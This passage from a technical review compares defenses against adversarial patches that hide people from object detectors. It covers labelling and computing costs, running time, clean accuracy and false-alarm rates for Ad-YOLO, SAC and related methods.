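The most useful single experiment would vary $\lambda$ from zero upward against a finished joint detector and, for each value, measure how many people the patch hides and how often the detector reports the patch. If hiding stopped working before the patch class went silent, the defenders' reply would be right. If a patch at some value of $\lambda$ did both, the patch class would have failed against a knowledgeable attacker. A test of this kind would also need the following:

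- At least one loss that targets the person's own box, so that a high score for the patch cannot absorb the whole attack, along with the usual highest-objectness loss.
- Several random starting patterns for each loss, with the worst result for the defender reported, including results with patches made against other models.
- The share of patch wearers for whom the detector reports neither the person nor the patch, at the threshold the operator would use, together with the rate of false patch reports on ordinary images.
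- The same attacks on the comparison model proposed earlier, trained on the same images without the patch labels.
- An attacker without the weights, who optimizes against a copy trained on different data, since this is a more realistic threat to most cameras.
- Printed versions of the most successful patches, filmed at several distances, because a pattern that balances two objectives on a screen may lose that balance in print.

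## What does a patch class cost in labelling, computing and accuracy?

Ji and colleagues found that the finished Ad-YOLO network detects ordinary objects almost as well as YOLOv2. This partly supports their claim that Ad-YOLO adds little overhead to a detector, but producing the network took about six times as much computing as training YOLOv2, and they did not measure how often it reports a patch that isn't there.

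### Labels for pasted patches

A program that pastes in a patch can also write its label. Zheng and colleagues used a program that saved a box and a pixel mask for each patch in the 94,000 images of APDE. At ten seconds a box, a person would need about 260 hours to draw one box per image, and masks take much longer.

The program still needs the people in each image to be labelled, because it attaches a hiding patch to every labelled person. Inria and COCO come with these labels, but an operator who wants to train on footage from their own cameras has to add them by hand or with an existing detector. The attack by Thys and colleagues used a detector, which leaves any person it misses unlabelled.

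### Labels for real photographs

For APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues asked each of the 20 volunteers to photograph three patches in at least five public places. Each volunteer took about 50 photographs, and every photograph needed a box around its patch. The paper doesn't describe how the boxes were drawn, but the patches weren't pasted in digitally, so the boxes couldn't be copied from a known position. Each photograph also has three separate judgments of the angle between patch and camera, which agreed for only about 70% of the images.

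The boxes weren't precise enough for a defense that erases patches, so Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline every patch by hand, reviewed the outlines manually, and computed more accurate boxes from them. Neither study reports how many hours its labelling took.

A joint detector needs more labels than a separate patch finder. Its training loss treats anything unlabelled as background, so if a photograph shows a patch, two pedestrians and a car but only the patch has a box, training penalizes the detector for finding the pedestrians and the car. APRICOT's photographs have no labels for ordinary objects. Researchers can use them as they are to train a one-class patch finder, but someone would have to label the ordinary objects before the photographs could safely be used to train a joint detector like Ad-YOLO.

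### What real photographs are good for

Photographs show how strong an attack is in the physical world. Braunegg and colleagues tested each patch both pasted into COCO images and in the volunteers' photographs. The table covers patches optimized against the detector being tested, and gives the share at which that detector reported the intended object, or any object.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
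|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Part of this drop comes from size. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than 10% of the image, photographed patches produced a detection of the intended object more often than pasted ones (15% against 7%), but a detection of any object less often (41% against 80%). Even in this group the pasted patches were mostly larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of printing and photographing.

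Photographs also contain distortions that simple pasting programs leave out. The program that Thys and colleagues used, for example, always keeps the patch flat and facing the camera. In APRICOT, the annotators judged that 61% of the patches were turned more than 5 degrees away from the camera, and about a quarter of the photographs show a patch on bent card.

Despite these distortions, training doesn't seem to require real photographs, since APRICOT's joint detectors learned from pasted patches alone and still found nearly all the printed ones. Real photographs are more useful for testing. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches in 540 frames and found that the defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The same test showed that PAD is weak on printed patches. A defender with a small annotation budget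 should probably train on pasted patches and label a few hundred real photographs for testing.

### Adding up Ad-YOLO's training

Ji and colleagues write that Ad-YOLO "requires very little computing resources". They report training Ad-YOLO and each YOLOv2 model for four days on four GPUs, and running each attack for one day on one GPU.

| Step | Runs | GPU-days per run | Total GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
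| train M0, the ordinary YOLOv2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| retrain it on patched images (M1, M2, M3) | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| attack the four models to make patches | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| train Ad-YOLO | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| all steps | | | 100 |

If the patches used to retrain M1 to M3 were among the 20 attacks, the total is about 100 GPU-days, compared with 16 for an ordinary YOLOv2. This excludes the computing used to make patches for testing the finished models.

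The claim is fair for the last step, because training Ad-YOLO takes as much computing as training any YOLOv2 on that much data. But Ji and colleagues also claim a large saving over adversarial training, which alternates between attacking and retraining and so can't run in parallel. They made their patch dataset by the same alternation. They could not start training M1 until the attacks on M0 had finished, and the same was true of each later model. Five four-day training runs and four one-day rounds of attacks take at least 24 days, however many GPUs are available. Ad-YOLO as they built it took more computing than M3, the adversarially trained model they compare it with, because M3 was one of the steps toward it.

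Reusing finished patches would reduce the computing needed to train a patch class, and training without running any attacks might reduce it further. APRICOT's noise-trained detector and the infrared defense POD both learned a useful patch class from patterns that take almost no time to generate. Nobody has trained Ad-YOLO on such patterns, so it is unknown whether it would remain robust.

Adversarial training has also come to need less computation since 2021. Li and colleagues report that PBCAT trains a robust detector with about as much computation as standard training, although it starts from a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training. If their result holds for other detectors, saving computation is no longer much of a reason to prefer a patch class.

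### Training a separate patch finder

SAC takes much less computing to train than a robust detector. Liu and colleagues trained its segmenter on pre-generated adversarial images for about three hours on one GPU, then ran one epoch of self-adversarial training on COCO, which took about eight hours on ten GPUs. The total is about 83 GPU-hours, or 3.5 GPU-days, excluding the time to generate the first set of images, which they don't report.

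For comparison, adversarially training Faster R-CNN itself on COCO took 32 hours per epoch on ten GPUs, so the ten epochs took 3,200 GPU-hours, or 133 GPU-days. An epoch for the segmenter took a quarter of the time, even though its attacks used 200 steps per image and the detector's only 30, because the segmenter is a far smaller network. These figures aren't directly comparable with Ad-YOLO's 100 GPU-days because the GPUs and datasets were different.

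A separate finder also takes less work to update. When a new kind of patch appears, the operator can retrain the finder without changing the object detector. With a joint detector, the operator has to retrain the network that finds people, then check that it still detects every other class.

### Running cost

Ji and colleagues claim that the patch class adds almost nothing to running time. They publish no timings, but the claim is plausible because the detector only has to output one extra number per box.

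A separate patch finder has to run on every frame in addition to the detector. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), whose defense adds randomized patches to an image to expose an attack, gives running times for several defenses. Most needed less than 0.1 seconds per image on average, DetectorGuard took slightly longer, and ObjectSeeker took more than 2 seconds.

The paper's own method processes about ten frames a second. Its speed depends on the scene because it skips its checks on images without candidate boxes, so a crowded street would take longer to process than an empty one.

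In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC was the fastest defense. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, so an operator would need about 300 copies running at once to keep up with one camera at ten frames a second.

The delay also depends on what the system does with detected patches. If it erases patches, a separate patch finder must finish before the object detector can start, so their running times add up. If it only raises an alarm, the two can run in parallel. A joint detector that erases patches needs a second pass only on frames where it has reported a patch, which should be rare.

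### Accuracy on ordinary images

On the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, Ji and colleagues measured an mAP of 73.05% for YOLOv2 and 72.35% for Ad-YOLO. The average loss was 0.70 points, but some individual classes changed by more.

| Class | YOLOv2 | Ad-YOLO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 56.64% | 53.42% | −3.22 |
| bird | 73.61% | 71.05% | −2.56 |
| potted plant | 51.20% | 48.90% | −2.30 |
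| person | 78.70% | 77.67% | −1.03 |
| television | 72.02% | 71.98% | −0.04 |
| cat | 81.86% | 83.50% | +1.64 |
| train | 82.31% | 85.98% | +3.67 |

AP fell for 16 of the 20 classes and rose for the other four. It hardly changed for televisions, although APRICOT's undefended detectors often mistook square patches for them, so the defended detector doesn't seem to be labelling objects that look like patches as patches. Nothing about patches explains the gain of almost 4 points for trains either, so much of the variation between classes is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Ji and colleagues report only one run of each model.

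On Inria's pedestrians, person AP was 88.13% for YOLOv2 and 86.91% for Ad-YOLO. This comparison favors Ad-YOLO, which had trained on other Inria photographs, while YOLOv2 had trained only on Pascal VOC. Extra pedestrian photographs would normally raise person AP, so the patched images or the new class may have lowered it by more than the measured 1.2 points.

M1, M2 and M3, which trained on patched images without a patch class, help to separate these two causes. In a second comparison, where the values differ slightly from those above, person AP without an attack was 88.03% for YOLOv2, 86.58% for Ad-YOLO, and 86.44%, 87.45% and 87.00% for M1, M2 and M3. Those three lost about as much as Ad-YOLO did, so the patched images seem to account for most of the loss. Adding the class may have lowered AP by a few tenths of a point, less than the spread among M1, M2 and M3.

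The effect on clean accuracy varies more in other experiments. Adding the class raised person AP on clean images by 1.4 to 1.7 points in the infrared experiments by Strack and colleagues, whereas the version of Ad-YOLO that Li and colleagues rebuilt on Faster R-CNN lost about 6 points. Some alternative defenses reduced clean accuracy more than either version of Ad-YOLO did. When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, its mAP on clean COCO images fell from 49.0% to 40.2%. Smoothing sharp gradients instead lowered it to 42.7%.

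### Why the benchmark shows almost no loss

Zheng and colleagues also found that Ad-YOLO lowered the average person AP of their 11 detectors on clean images only from 92.70% to 92.69%. This differs from the loss that Ji and colleagues measured, because the benchmark uses Ad-YOLO only to supply masks, so its own ability to find people doesn't affect the score. Clean AP can fall only if Ad-YOLO reports a patch in a clean image and the resulting black rectangle disturbs the other detector.

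| Defense | Mean person AP on clean images |
|---|---|
| none | 92.70% |
| SAC | 92.70% |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69% |
| NAPGuard | 92.68% |
| PAD | 91.41% |
| NutNet | 89.41% |
| LGS | 86.64% |
| DIFFender | 86.55% |

Ad-YOLO left the accuracy of ten of the 11 detectors unchanged and lowered DDETR's by 0.03 points, so it must have drawn at least one false mask. It may have drawn others, since a black rectangle on a wall or a parked car rarely changes whether a detector finds a person, but evidently few affected accuracy. NutNet and LGS lowered accuracy by 3 and 6 points because they tend to mistake background for patches.

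A defense that never reported a patch would also score 92.70% in this test. Part of Ad-YOLO's good result may therefore come from reporting few patches, which may also explain its poor result on patched images, where its masks overlapped even the familiar AdvPatch patterns by less than 18%. A fair test would measure, at the same threshold, both the share of patches found and the share of clean images with a false report.

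### False alarms

The most important false alarms are those a detector raises over weeks of patch-free footage. Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second and the detector reports a nonexistent patch in 0.1% of frames. That makes 864 false alarms among the 864,000 frames recorded each day, and a guard who spent ten seconds on each would spend 2.4 hours a day on them. If someone wearing a patch also walked past for 20 seconds, and the detector found the patch in all 200 frames, about four out of five alarms would still be false.

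Counting alarms by frame exaggerates the problem in one way, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Those 864 alarms could all come from one colorful umbrella that stayed in view for a minute and a half. Requiring a detection in several consecutive frames removes brief flickers, but not the umbrella. With a fixed camera, the operator can ignore an area where a mural keeps setting off alarms, but this gives an attacker a safe place to stand. Ignoring fixed areas is impractical for a car, which keeps passing new murals.

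The false alarm rate should depend heavily on the place, because APRICOT's worst false alarms were mostly colorful, highly textured objects, and a market or a playground has many more of these than a parking garage. Braunegg and colleagues also tried flagging areas that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, but this method raised false alarms on foliage. To reduce false alarms, the operator can add clean photographs of the site to the training set, and these need no patch labels. The operator can also raise the reporting threshold for the patch class alone, which doesn't change the person boxes but makes the detector miss more patches.

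Published results rarely give the number an operator needs. Ji and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Zheng and colleagues report AP on clean images, which hides harmless masks. Braunegg and colleagues do plot false-positive rates for two other ways of flagging patches, but they count detections in one case and windows of 32 × 32 pixels in the other. The unit makes a large difference:

- Their detector made 4,428 detections in 873 photographs, or about five per photograph. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, about one photograph in 21 would contain a false alarm.
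- A 600 × 600 image holds 324 whole windows. If 1% of them were wrongly flagged, independently of each other, 96% of images would contain a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues did count images, but they tested only 100 clean ones, and their alarm uses no patch class. A larger count would take little effort, since Braunegg and colleagues suggest pairing APRICOT with COCO's validation and test images when an experiment needs photographs without patches. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on COCO's 5,000 validation images, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is below about 0.06%, which still allows more than 500 false alarms a day at ten frames a second. To show with the same confidence that a camera raises fewer than one false alarm a day, an operator would need about three days of its footage without any.
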